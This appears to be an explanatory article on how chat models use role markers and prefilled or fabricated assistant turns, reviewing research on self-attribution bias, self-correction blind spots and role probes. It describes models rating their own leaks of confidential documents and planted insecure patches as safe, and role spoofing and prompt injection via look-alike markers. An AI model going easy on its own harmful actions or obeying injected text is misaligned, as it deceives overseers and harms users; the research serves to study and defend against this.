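# Chat role markers and prefilled assistant turns as signals of who wrote a text

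## How a chat model is told who said what

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a large language model trained to take part in conversations. It reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software around the model picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

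That one sequence has to hold the text from every party to a conversation. It includes standing instructions from the company that runs the application, questions from a person, and data that programs return, such as search results or weather data. It also includes the model's earlier replies, because the model has no other record of what it wrote. To show where each passage came from, the application adds markers that label it as system, user, assistant or tool output.

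How a model uses these labels is an open question. It might use them to tell who wrote a passage, and it might treat text under the assistant label as its own earlier statement and stand by it. Or the labels might matter much less than their names suggest. The answer matters in practice for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, because many of them load notes from earlier sessions and somebody has to choose which role to put those notes under.

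### One stream of tokens

A chat template is the fixed set of rules that turns a list of messages into a token sequence. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the messages, tool calls and tool outputs of a conversation all end up in a single stream, and that the template marks where each message starts and ends and whose it is.

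OpenAI published a description of the Harmony chat template in August 2025, alongside the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. In the example on OpenAI's page for the Harmony software library, a special token marks the start of the first message. The plain word "system" follows, and then a second special token ends the header and begins the content. The content names the model as ChatGPT and gives a knowledge cutoff, the current date and a reasoning level. An end marker closes the message. The next message has the same structure, with the word "developer" in its header. It contains an instruction to always answer in riddles and a description of two functions, one of which returns the current weather. Most templates have a single system role, but Harmony splits it into system and developer roles. XTuner's *Chat Template Description* lists reasoning effort, background facts and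 built-in tools as contents of the system message. After the developer message, a user message asks about the weather in San Francisco.

To get a reply, the application ends the stream with an unfinished header after the user's end marker, made up of another start marker and the word "assistant". The likely continuation is an assistant message, so the model writes one.

Before calling the function to answer the weather question, the model writes some reasoning on the "analysis" channel, one of three channels that separate private reasoning, tool calls and the final answer. It closes that message, then writes a new start marker and the word "assistant" itself, as shown in OpenAI documentation quoted in a Hugging Face discussion, *Errors in chat template compared to spec*. So the application writes the first assistant header of a reply and the model writes the later ones. The second message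 goes out on the "commentary" channel. It is addressed to the weather function, contains the city, and ends with a special token that signals a call. The software stops the model, runs the function and appends the result. According to *harmony render*, from the documentation of vllm-mlx, a program that runs these models, the header of a tool result contains the function's name and lists the assistant as addressee. Another assistant header follows, and the model writes its answer for the user.

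A user can type the characters that spell out a start marker, but only the template can insert the special token itself. When those characters appear inside a message, the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits them into several ordinary tokens. Edelman and colleagues compare the problem this solves to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The role name after the marker is an ordinary word, but no user can exactly imitate its position right after a genuine special token. A model could therefore tell whose text it is reading by finding the latest genuine marker and reading the next word, and Edelman and colleagues point out that a two-layer transformer could do this. Trained models do not reliably work that way; the same researchers found that the models also rely on writing style and look-alike markers.

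### Writing in the model's turn

Whoever controls the stream can write in the assistant role. A prefill, in the broad sense, is any text that someone other than the model places in that role, and it comes in two forms.

One form of prefilled turn is the unfinished reply. In the weather example, the application would add the words "It is snowing in San Francisco, so" after the last assistant header and leave out the end marker. The model then has to continue a sentence it did not start. The other form is the fabricated earlier reply. The application writes a whole assistant message about snow, closes it with an end marker, adds a new user message asking what to wear, and opens a new assistant header. The model now starts its own message and can correct the earlier one. This difference matters for any experiment on commitment, because grammar alone pushes a model to go along with half a sentence.

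In both forms the stream looks just as it would if the model had written the words. A language model computes

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ),

the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far, and nothing else enters the calculation. Suppose a person types, token for token, the sentence that the model would have produced. Every later probability is then the same as if the model had produced it. The intermediate results that the software keeps to save time make no difference, since they too depend only on the tokens. Having written a text leaves no trace in the model's input apart from the text. If a model can notice an insertion at all, it must be because the inserted words differ from what it would have written or clash with something else in the stream.

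In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended writing the start of Claude's reply, called a prefill, to set an output format or keep Claude in character during role-play. The company has since withdrawn prefilling from its newer models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* dates the change to Claude 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview and explains that better instruction following has made most uses unnecessary. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, Claude 4.5 and earlier models accept a prefill until they retire, while all other models return an error. Its sample request, which still runs on Claude Opus 4.5, asks for the Latin word for ant, lists three options labelled by letter, and starts the answer up to an open bracket. The model returns the single letter C. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms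 the error for the company's newest models.

Developers can still fabricate earlier assistant replies. Anthropic tells them that they may write these messages themselves, and uses "prefill" only for an assistant message in last place. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public document that sets out how its models should behave, also allows developers to send any sequence of messages, including assistant messages that the assistant never generated. With open-weight models such as gpt-oss, whoever runs the model builds the stream and can either fabricate earlier replies or prefill the last one. An outside researcher who wants to start a sentence for the model and watch it continue must therefore use open-weight models, older Claude models or some other interface that still permits prefilling.

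Current Claude models reason before they answer, and the interface returns this reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block" that the developer sends back with the next request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a recent check on these blocks. If the developer has changed the system prompt, the tools or any message before a block, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to newer accounts on several other models. It is meant to hinder distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's output, not to help Claude recognise its own words. Unlike the role markers, it tests where a text came from, but it runs on Anthropic's servers before the model reads anything, and it covers only the reasoning. A developer can still invent a whole conversation, including Claude's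 replies, as long as it includes no genuine thinking block.

### Why the assistant role is different in training

A chat model learns to write the text in the assistant role and reads the text in the other roles. OpenAI states in the Model Spec that it has fine-tuned its models on inputs formatted as conversations, in which the model "is only designed to play one participant".

The usual way to bring this about in supervised training, where a model learns from example conversations, is to compute the loss on assistant tokens only. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce:

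L = −Σₜ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Each term measures how badly the model predicted one token. The mask mₜ equals 1 when token t belongs to an assistant message and 0 when it belongs to a system, user or tool message, so training does not reward the model for predicting what a user will type. User text still affects the result because the model uses it to predict the reply. Some developers count only the last reply of each conversation, and others use no mask.

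Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model writes replies and a grader scores them, has the same asymmetry for a different reason. Training raises the probability of the tokens in replies that score well, but it can do this only for tokens the model chose. A tool result in the middle of the transcript may determine whether the task succeeds, but training does not make that result more likely, because the model did not write it.

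The loss mask depends on the role marker, not on who wrote the words, so it doesn't teach the model about authorship. In supervised training, people or another model have usually written the assistant messages, so they are foreign text ("off-policy"), meaning text from someone other than the model being trained. In reinforcement learning, the assistant messages are mostly own text ("on-policy"), which the model has just generated. A finished chat model has therefore been trained on both kinds under the same marker. In both stages, a good reply is normally consistent with the assistant messages before it. A model could learn to agree with assistant text from that regularity alone, whether or not it represents the text as its own.

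### Rank and authorship

A role marker gives a message a rank, which determines whose instruction prevails when instructions conflict, and it also gives some information about who wrote the message. Most of the published rules concern rank.

Wallace and colleagues proposed the best-known scheme, the "instruction hierarchy", in 2024. *Position, Role or Label* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) summarizes it as ranking system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs. This order is meant to keep a sentence on a web page, which reaches the model as tool output, from overriding the instructions of the person who asked for the page.

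OpenAI's Model Spec has more levels of authority. From highest to lowest, they are: root rules, which no message can override; system messages, which only OpenAI can supply; developer messages; user messages; and guidelines, which context can implicitly override. The October 2025 version places assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text below all of these, in a level named "No Authority". It adds that the model should not let lower-level content, including its own previous messages, influence how it interprets higher-level principles. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a change that same month lets a model treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority in some cases, if this fits what the user wants. The notes list no later change to the standing of assistant or tool messages up to the update of August 18, 2026. Modal, a cloud computing company, instead describes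 Harmony's order as system, developer, user, assistant, tool, which puts the assistant one level above tools.

Rank and authorship vary independently. Assistant and tool messages share the lowest level of the Model Spec, although a model writes assistant messages and a program writes tool messages. One author can also send messages at two ranks, since the Spec notes that OpenAI sometimes acts as the developer. "No authority" means that an earlier assistant message cannot give instructions. It doesn't settle whether the model should keep to a promise or a factual claim in that message, because these are not instructions.

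The Model Spec defines the role field as the source of each message and says that assistant messages are "sampled from the language model". But it also lets developers send assistant messages that no model produced, and it describes the user role as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model" as well as a place for what users type. In practice, a marker is the application's claim about where a text came from, which is usually true but which nobody checks.

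### Three senses of "author"

Laddha and colleagues observe that changing the source of a text normally changes its position in the input, its role and its label all at once. A system prompt comes first, has the system role and reads like a policy, so a model that obeys it could be responding to any of these. A system message does not always have to come first. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes system messages that arrive late in a conversation and take precedence over earlier ones, but the template of Qwen 3.5, a family of open-weight models from China, rejects a system message anywhere except at the start.

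"The author of this passage" can mean whoever generated the text, the party whose role marker it carries, or whoever is named by an authorship label, meaning surrounding words such as "your saved note". In an ordinary chat the first two are the same and there is no label, but they differ more often than one might expect.

| Passage | Who generated it | Role | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented reply in an earlier assistant message | A developer | Assistant | None |
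| Replies by Claude Fable 5.1, after the developer moves the conversation to Fable 5.2 | A different Claude model | Assistant | None |
| An interrupted reply that the developer quotes back for the model to continue | The same model | User | "Your previous response" |
| An operator's policy in a test of conflicting instructions | Claude Opus 5 agents | User | Operator policy |
| A memory note in the same test | Claude Opus 5 agents | User | "Your saved note from an earlier session" |

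In the first two rows, the role doesn't match who generated the text. This can happen without any deception, because Anthropic supports switching models in mid-conversation, and the new model then reads another model's replies under its own marker. The third row comes from Anthropic's advice on replacing prefills. A developer who used to resume an interrupted reply by prefilling it should now put its last words into a user message and ask the model to continue, which moves the model's own text out of the assistant role.

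The last two rows are from WhoWins, the benchmark that Laddha and colleagues built. Claude Opus 5 agents wrote its scenarios, and the researchers ran them on Qwen and gpt-oss models. One arrangement puts the operator's policy in a user message under an operator's label, so the role and label disagree. In the memory note, a Qwen model receives a sentence that a Claude model generated, in the user's role, under a label that attributes it to the Qwen model itself. The same conversations also contain a call to a configuration tool, which was placed under the assistant marker before the tested model first read them.

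The interrupted reply and the memory note both arrive in the user role with a label containing "your", but the label is true in one case and false in the other. The role markers don't distinguish the two cases, so any difference in how a model treats them must come from the wording of the passages or from what surrounds them.

Researchers explain how models respond to such cases in three ways. On the role view, the model identifies the author by the role marker, so it treats text in the assistant turn as its own, whoever wrote it. On the text view, the model relies on style and content, so it treats a passage that reads like a user's request as a user's request, and one that reads like its own prose as its own, whatever the marker. On the placement view, the effects come from the order of the passages, their exact wording and habits from training, and the model need not have any sense of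 who wrote what.

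## The view that a model treats assistant-role text as its own commitment

If the role view is right, moving a passage from a user message into an assistant message, with its wording unchanged, should make the model slower to criticise, correct or abandon it. Several groups have tested this prediction or something close to it since 2025. It mostly holds, and the effect is sometimes large. But the size of the effect also depends on things the role marker doesn't convey, above all whether the model actually wrote the passage.

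### One action, rated in two roles

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate actions, such as a change to a program or a forwarded email, in three formats. In the baseline, the first user message in a new conversation presented the action as a proposal and asked for a rating. In the previous-turn format, the action appeared in an earlier assistant message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in one reply. They call it self-attribution bias when a model rates the same action as safer or more correct in an assistant turn than in the baseline.

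Their test of correctness used SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software, from which they picked bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix. Each tested model wrote a patch, the software's own tests showed whether it worked, and the model rated its correctness out of ten. To see how well the ratings told good patches from bad ones, the researchers computed the AUROC. If we draw one working patch and one failing patch at random, the AUROC is the probability that the working patch has the higher rating, where a tie counts as half:

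AUROC = P(working rated higher) + ½ · P(both rated the same).

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ratings give 1. The AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, where the ratings misordered about one pair in a hundred. It fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and to 0.89 in the same-turn format, where the ratings misordered about one pair in nine.

The AUROC dropped because the ratings of failing patches rose by more than the ratings of working ones. Adding a point to every rating would not have lowered it, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings.

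In a second test, the researchers hid instructions to write unsafe code, such as database queries open to attack, in code comments disguised as maintainers' notes. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions, so every remaining patch had a security flaw. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when the format implied that they had written it.

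The most extreme shifts came from simulated office work, in which an AI assistant reads company email under threat of replacement and can leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction also occurred but were five to ten times rarer. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier abstract on the same bias, reports a more ordinary shift. After the experimenters forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

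Khullar and colleagues excluded from these results the computer-use runs in which a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action or did something safer instead. This is reasonable for comparing ratings of the same action, but it removes the cases in which a model most openly rejected the text in its own turn. The remaining runs therefore probably overstate how readily models accept such text as theirs.

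The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different budgets of hidden reasoning before it rated risky code, and found no consistent change in the bias. The bias weakened with longer reasoning in some cases, which they tentatively attribute to the conversation becoming less like one the model would have produced itself.

The researchers also showed models insecure patches in the baseline format and told them that the patch was their own, that another model had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten across these conditions. Putting a model's own patch in the assistant turn shifted its ratings much more. This is the study's strongest evidence for the role view, since position in the conversation had an effect that an explicit statement of authorship did not.

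### Own text and foreign text

Khullar and colleagues had models rate each other's work in the same formats, and on code the leniency mostly disappeared. If the role marker alone caused the leniency, GPT-5 would have been as lenient toward a Claude patch in its assistant turn as toward one of its own.

| Who generated the action | In a user turn | In an assistant turn |
|---|---|---|
| The rating model | Ratings separate working from failing patches almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99) | AUROC falls to 0.92 (previous turn) or 0.89 (same turn); approval of unsafe patches rises up to fivefold |
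| Another model or a person | Ratings of code stay close to those for own text | On code, AUROC stays at 0.99 and the shift often vanishes; on computer use, ratings of risk still fall; on essays, seven of ten models become harsher |

On code, the bias appears only when the patch is in an assistant turn and the model wrote it. Models are not especially lenient towards their own patches in a user turn, so a preference for their own style alone can't be the cause. The wording of the baseline question can't be the cause either, because if it only made ratings harsher, the gap between the formats would be just as wide for other models' patches.

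This is hard to explain on the role view because, as described in the previous section, writing a text leaves no trace in the model's input apart from the text itself. In the previous-turn format, the researchers put the finished patch back into the conversation as a prefill. If a model still treats its own patch differently from one it didn't write, it must be reacting to the words, perhaps to how predictable it finds them.

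Two details complicate the comparison in the table. First, the AUROC figures for the assistant turn come from patches that GPT-5 wrote. GPT-5 rated them in the own-text case and Claude Sonnet 4 in the foreign-text case, so the two cases differ in the rating model as well as in whether that model wrote the text. The paper also includes a full grid of rating and writing models, which is better evidence, and there too the bias is concentrated in the cells where a model rates its own text. Second, according to the appendix, the rating model in these grids "is told the output was generated by a different model", but the prompts printed for the assistant-turn formats contain no such statement. If the models did get one, the grid compares unlabeled own text with foreign text labeled as such, and the label could explain part of the difference.

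On computer use, the role marker does seem to be enough to lower a model's risk ratings. The researchers collected 200 scenarios with fixed actions that none of the rating models had generated. Half involve phishing or scam emails, and the rest include fake technical support and malware pop-ups. Models still rated the actions as less risky when they appeared in the model's own turn. One possible reason is that a click on a link looks the same whoever makes it, so it provides no evidence against the marker, unlike a fifty-line patch, which contains many choices that another model would have made differently.

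Results for foreign essays on ethical dilemmas are more mixed. Averaged over all essays, three of ten models rated an essay as less harmful when it appeared in their own turn, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had the largest such shift, at 0.74 points. The other seven rated it as more harmful, including Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, which shifted by 2.42 points. Elsewhere the paper describes lenient shifts on essays as more common than harsh ones. Both can be true if the lenient shifts are mostly small and the harsh ones are large, but a model that becomes harsher on average is hardly treating the text as its own commitment.

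### Errors that models leave standing

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether a model corrects a mistake without being asked. The simplest items are questions like "What is the answer of 1 + 1?", followed by the sentence "The answer is 3." In the external condition, this sentence ends the user's message and the model starts a new reply. In the internal condition, it begins the assistant's reply and the model continues from there. In the paper's example, the model corrects the user at some length and suggests trying a calculator or counting blocks, but when the same sentence is in its own reply, it ends the turn without correcting the mistake.

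Tsui calls the gap between the two conditions the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in the assistant turn) / P(right answer | error in the user turn).

On the simple questions, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% of the time when it was in its own reply, a blind spot of 57%. The formula takes the model's success in correcting the user's error as proof that it knows better, so ignorance can't explain the gap. The benchmark has 286 of these simple questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors that GPT-4.1 inserted, and 448 harder problems with genuine errors by language models.

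Fourteen open-weight models that answer without a separate reasoning stage had an average blind spot of 64.5%, compared with 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. These effects are much larger than those Khullar and colleagues found for foreign text, although Tsui's errors are also foreign text. This may be because the assistant's message is still open in Tsui's internal condition, so the model would have to interrupt its own reply to correct it, while a model that gives a rating has reached a new turn and been explicitly asked to judge. Tsui acknowledges that role and position in the turn change together in this design, and therefore makes claims about conversational role, not authorship.

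Adding the single word "Wait" after the error also reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and "But" and "However" helped less. Such a large effect from one word would be surprising if models were firmly committed to the text. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the rarity of corrections in training data. In ordinary collections of example conversations, the typical reply contains no words like "wait" or "hold on", while in two collections written by reasoning models, it contains 30 and 170 of them. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples of this kind, almost none of them about mathematics, its blind spot on the mathematical tests shrank by 76.0%.

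Tests with planted errors show what a model can overlook, but not how often it overlooks its own errors. To measure this, Tsui took errors that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into a user message. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors the models had the knowledge to catch. They missed the rest in both roles, possibly because they lacked that knowledge.

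Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, tried to derive the blind spot mathematically. They describe the model's internal state as a vector h that changes from step to step, and multiply the derivatives of all the steps:

F = J₁ · J₂ · … · J_T, where J_t = ∂h_t / ∂h_{t−1}.

The spectral radius ρ of F is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Under repeated application of F, a small disturbance dies away if ρ is below 1, and some disturbances grow if ρ is above 1. The theory is that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the model's confidence then moves with the error. A word like "Wait" is supposed to help if its strength κ exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

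The argument doesn't hold up. The proof of the threshold derives that κ must be smaller than this value and then states the opposite. To reproduce the effect of "Wait", the paper sets ρ to 0.95, where its own theory predicts no blind spot to remove. The explanation depends on a difference between errors the model generates and errors it receives as input, but Tsui inserted the error as input in both conditions. The theory also omits role markers, the only thing that indicates to the model whose sentence it is reading.

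### The same claim under another role

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to separating the role from the position. They let a model work through a problem, then inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into its reasoning as a thought block in the assistant turn. They kept 30 problems per setting in which the model continued without objecting, then asked it to check its reasoning and name any wrong result. In the comparison conditions, they also added a byte-identical copy of the false step as a user message, a calculator's response or a memory block in a system message.

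In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, copying the false step into at least one of these outside roles significantly raised the share of replies that named and rejected it. The best outside role added between 23 and 93 percentage points. In mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B never flagged the step when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but flagged it 60% of the time when a user message contained a copy and 87% of the time when a memory block did. For Claude Sonnet 4, the share rose from 53% to 93%.

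When the researchers instead repeated the step inside the model's own reasoning, the gain was only 6.7 points and not statistically significant, which suggests that the second copy does more than point to the mistake. They also tried setting the copy off without a role. Qwen2.5 72B flagged 17% of the false steps with no copy, 33% with a copy in square brackets, 40% with a copy between two meaningless tags, and 70% with a memory block in a system message. They attribute the last 30-point increase to the role. However, the system message also introduced the word "memory", and a nonsense word in its place worked less well, so part of the increase comes from the wording.

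The differences between roles also don't seem to follow a simple division between the model's own text and external text. A calculator's response is as external as a user's message, yet on mathematics it added only 3 points for Llama 3.3 70B, but 73 for Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model. Some of this difference may come from the models' templates, which write the tool role in very different ways.

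The models often detected that the step was wrong. Many recomputed the result and gave the right final answer without mentioning the false step, and changing the role barely affected the final answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check the step but have little practice at rejecting lines in their own reasoning, because their training consists mostly of responding to messages from others. They relate this to an earlier finding that most chat models trust a user's statement over an assistant's when the two conflict. If they are right, a model's failure to mention an error is poor evidence of commitment to that error, since a model committed to 5 × 16 = 96 would use 96 in its answer.

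Most of these figures describe models from 2024 and 2025, and some have held up better than others. Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models, some of which did slightly better after an error in their own reply. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, flagged every false step in every condition, and that gpt-oss-20B flagged 77% without help. Qwen3 30B, also a reasoning model, still gained 30 points from the memory block. Anthropic's newer models reject an unfinished reply, so nobody outside the company can repeat Tsui's internal condition on them.

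Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, offers indirect evidence on a newer model. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The model then reviewed each one either in the session that had produced it or in a fresh session that contained only the work under review. Song scored the reviews by F1, which is high only when a review finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. Fresh sessions scored 28.6% and a single review in the old session scored 27.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A repeated review in the old session scored 21.7%, clearly worse than a fresh one.

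The evidence is too weak to conclude that the problem has gone away. Song left out one of three runs of the single review because its records couldn't be verified, and with that run included, the fresh session would have won by a significant margin. A fresh session also removes the entire history, not only the role marker. Planted errors are also text the model didn't write, and Khullar and colleagues found little bias for such text on code.

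The rating bias may have persisted more than the blind spot. Khullar and colleagues found the bias in reasoning models, and more reasoning didn't reliably reduce it. A model that has learned to interrupt a calculation with "wait" can apparently still rate a finished patch too highly.

### Sticking to a visible answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, studied commitment in the everyday sense of not changing one's mind. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, which of two latitudes was a given city's. In a second prompt they repeated the exchange, with the model's answer (such as "b") either visible in its turn or replaced by "xx". They then added a user message that gave advice from another language model, stated that model's accuracy, and let Gemma change its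 answer. The researchers had invented the adviser, and they set its advice to agree, disagree or reveal nothing, and its stated accuracy to anything from 50% to 100%.

This design has an advantage over similar experiments on people, who can't forget their first answer when asked to. Putting "xx" in the model's turn removes the first answer from the input, but the experimenters still know what it was.

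Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer after uninformative advice. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this gave the model no new information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues call this effect choice-supportive bias, a term psychologists use for a related tendency in people.

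In a second sense, closer to the original one in psychology, choice-supportive bias means crediting a chosen option with more good features than it has. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency in GPT-4o, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o credited chosen options with good features more often than rejected ones, by a difference of 0.12, and training on a few thousand balanced examples cut that difference to 0.01. This suggests that the model picked up the bias from its data.

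Kumaran and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the model's attachment to an answer shown in its own turn. The first was that the model just copies the letter it sees. When they asked which of two numbers was even, a task the model always gets right, and put the wrong answer in its turn, it changed that answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when its actual answer was visible. The second was that the model favors anything in its input over what it learned in training. The bias was about as strong with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt.

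The even-number test also shows the limits of the model's attachment to assistant-role text. The model dropped a wrong answer three times out of four, even though the answer was in its own turn, under its own marker. The task was trivial, like Tsui's simplest questions, but here the wrong answer was in a finished turn and the user had just offered a chance to change it.

Contrary advice also often led models to give up their answers. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma 3 12B gave up a hidden answer in 85.0% of cases but a visible one in only 39.2%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 87.9% and 83.8%. Seeing its answer made a larger difference for GPT-4o when the advice was uninformative. It then gave up a hidden answer in 35.2% of cases and a visible one in 0.7%.

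In a further experiment, the effect disappeared when the second user message attributed the visible answer to another language model of similar size. The model changed a visible answer in 33.2% of cases and a hidden one in 31.3%, a difference that was not significant. Kumaran and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the model keeps an answer only if it takes the answer to be its own.

### Why a label matters in one study and hardly at all in the other

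Khullar and colleagues found that saying who wrote a patch hardly changed its rating. In the latitude experiment, a short statement about who gave the answer eliminated the effect. Both results concern authorship labels, so they seem to contradict each other.

The most likely reason is that one study tested whether a label could create a bias, and the other tested whether a label could remove one. Khullar and colleagues attached "your own" to a patch in a user message, where nothing else suggested that the model had written it, and the label didn't create a bias. Kumaran and colleagues started with an answer for which the model already showed the bias, and the label removed it. In the prompt printed in their supplement, only the second user message changed, so the answer apparently stayed in the model's turn while the user said that it came from elsewhere. The two findings are compatible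 if the assistant role makes a model treat a text as its own by default, and if a plain statement can cancel that default but can't create it in a user message. This would also fit the odd sentence in the appendix of the code study. If the rating models were in fact told that a foreign patch came from another model, the statement may have removed their leniency in the same way.

The kind of passage could also matter. A model can find the security flaw in a patch by inspecting it, whoever wrote it. When the passage is just the letter "b", the model has little evidence besides where the letter came from and an uncertain memory of the city's latitude. The even-number test supports this explanation, since the model mostly ignored the source of an answer that it could check. But the explanation is incomplete, because moving the model's own patches into the assistant turn changes their ratings,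 even though the model can inspect them in either place.

The bias may instead have disappeared because the new prompt changed more than the author. It adds that the other model's accuracy is unknown, and it asks whether to change that model's answer rather than "your original answer". Any sensible reader would give little weight to an answer of unknown accuracy, so the model may have done the same, whether or not it was attached to the answer before. Testing this would require telling the model that the answer is its own and of unknown accuracy, which the paper's other control experiments don't do.

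Differences between the models are harder to rule out. Gemma 3 12B is smaller than any of the open-weight models Khullar and colleagues used to rate patches, and a small model may take a statement about authorship more literally.

If the first explanation is right, the role view needs a correction. In the latitude experiment, the answer was marked as the assistant's, but the user said it came from another model, and the model behaved as if the user was right. On this explanation, the model assumes by default that assistant-role text is its own, but drops that assumption when someone contradicts it and, at least on code, when the text doesn't look like its own.

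## The view that the text itself shows who wrote it

On the text view, a model infers who wrote a passage from its style and content, and the role marker adds little. This would usually identify the writer correctly in ordinary conversations, because users often write short questions, tools return structured data, and chat models have a recognisable style. When Khullar and colleagues placed patches in the assistant turn, the rating model's leniency depended mostly on whether it had written the patch. The text view explains this result, which is hard to explain on the role view.

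### Reading a role from the model's activations

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for signs of the speaker in language models' activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token at every layer. A role probe is a simple classifier that predicts from these numbers which role the model assigns to the token. In ordinary conversations, the role markers and the style always agree, so if a probe were trained on them, nobody could tell which of the two it had learned to detect.

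To avoid this, the researchers used text that belongs to no role. They took passages of web text and wrapped each one in the markers of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. This gave about 1,250 sequences per model. Because the words in the five copies were identical, a probe could only learn what the markers did to the activations. The researchers also added filler text so that a passage's position wouldn't reveal its role. They then recorded the activations of the passages, left out the markers themselves, and trained a linear classifier at each layer:

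P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σₛ exp(w_s · h + b_s).

Here h is the list of activations for one token, and training sets the weights w_r and b_r for each role r. The probe outputs a probability for every role. If a token scores 85% for reasoning, its activations are, by the probe's measure, much like those of web text inside reasoning markers.

Next, they applied the probes to a harmless conversation about gardening. A user asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes, then whether a beginner in Austin, Texas, should grow them indoors or outdoors. The model reasons briefly before each answer. They ran the same words through the model with the correct markers, with no markers, and with everything inside a single user message.

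| Part of the conversation | Score | Correct markers | No markers | All in a user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The user's questions | User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| The model's answers | Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The scores barely moved. Even inside the user message, the model's reasoning scored only 2% as user text, and its answers scored 1%.

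The pattern held in a larger test with 200 conversations and four open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. When Ye and colleagues moved people's messages from user markers to tool markers, the average user score fell from 84–100% to 76–88%, depending on the model, and the tool score never reached 20%. When they put replies that the tested models had written themselves inside tool markers, the assistant score stayed at 85–98%. The researchers describe the markers' effect as a weak offset to the effect of style.

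The probes are also evidence that markers matter, because they could be trained only if markers affect the activations of identical web text. Ye and colleagues found that a distinctive style outweighs the marker, which leaves open what happens when a passage has no distinctive style. Their check on the probes may also have favored style. They accepted a probe only if it identified the roles in real, correctly marked conversations, where a probe that happens to respond to style has an advantage.

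Edelman and colleagues, who built on this work, call the original probes inconsistent. They got more reliable ones by training on whole conversations filled with random tokens instead of single messages. A probe's score also doesn't show by itself that the model acts on what the probe detects. The best evidence that it does comes from security tests, in which both groups found that models often give text the authority of the role it resembles.

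### Content and structure

A simpler way to find out whom a model treats as the sender is to ask it. In a task called "Who Said What", Edelman and colleagues gave a model a conversation, quoted a few words that appeared in it only once, and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No".

Two versions of the task separate content cues from structural cues. In the first, the researchers joined the contents of several consecutive messages into one, so the style of the quoted words suggested the wrong sender and only the markers indicated the right one. In the second, they filled all messages with random web text, so style gave no information, and added formatting that falsely suggested a change of speaker.

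The models relied on content and structure to different degrees. Imitation structure misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but content rarely did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with misleading structure. This counts against a strong version of the text view, under which style should have misled both models. The researchers warn that the results change with the wording of the question, so the difference between the models may be smaller than it looks.

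The difference from the probe results may come partly from the method. A model asked about the sender can use the markers when it answers, even if its activations for the passage itself mostly reflect style. The two groups also tested different models.

### Why training can leave a fragile rule

Edelman and colleagues explain why training may not teach a model the simple rule of identifying the sender by the genuine marker. In ordinary conversations, the style, the formatting and the genuine marker all point to the same sender, so a model that follows any of them does well.

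They make the point with a small transformer that has to tell user messages from tool messages. Each word x gets a content score,

ℓ(x) = log(P_user(x) / P_tool(x)),

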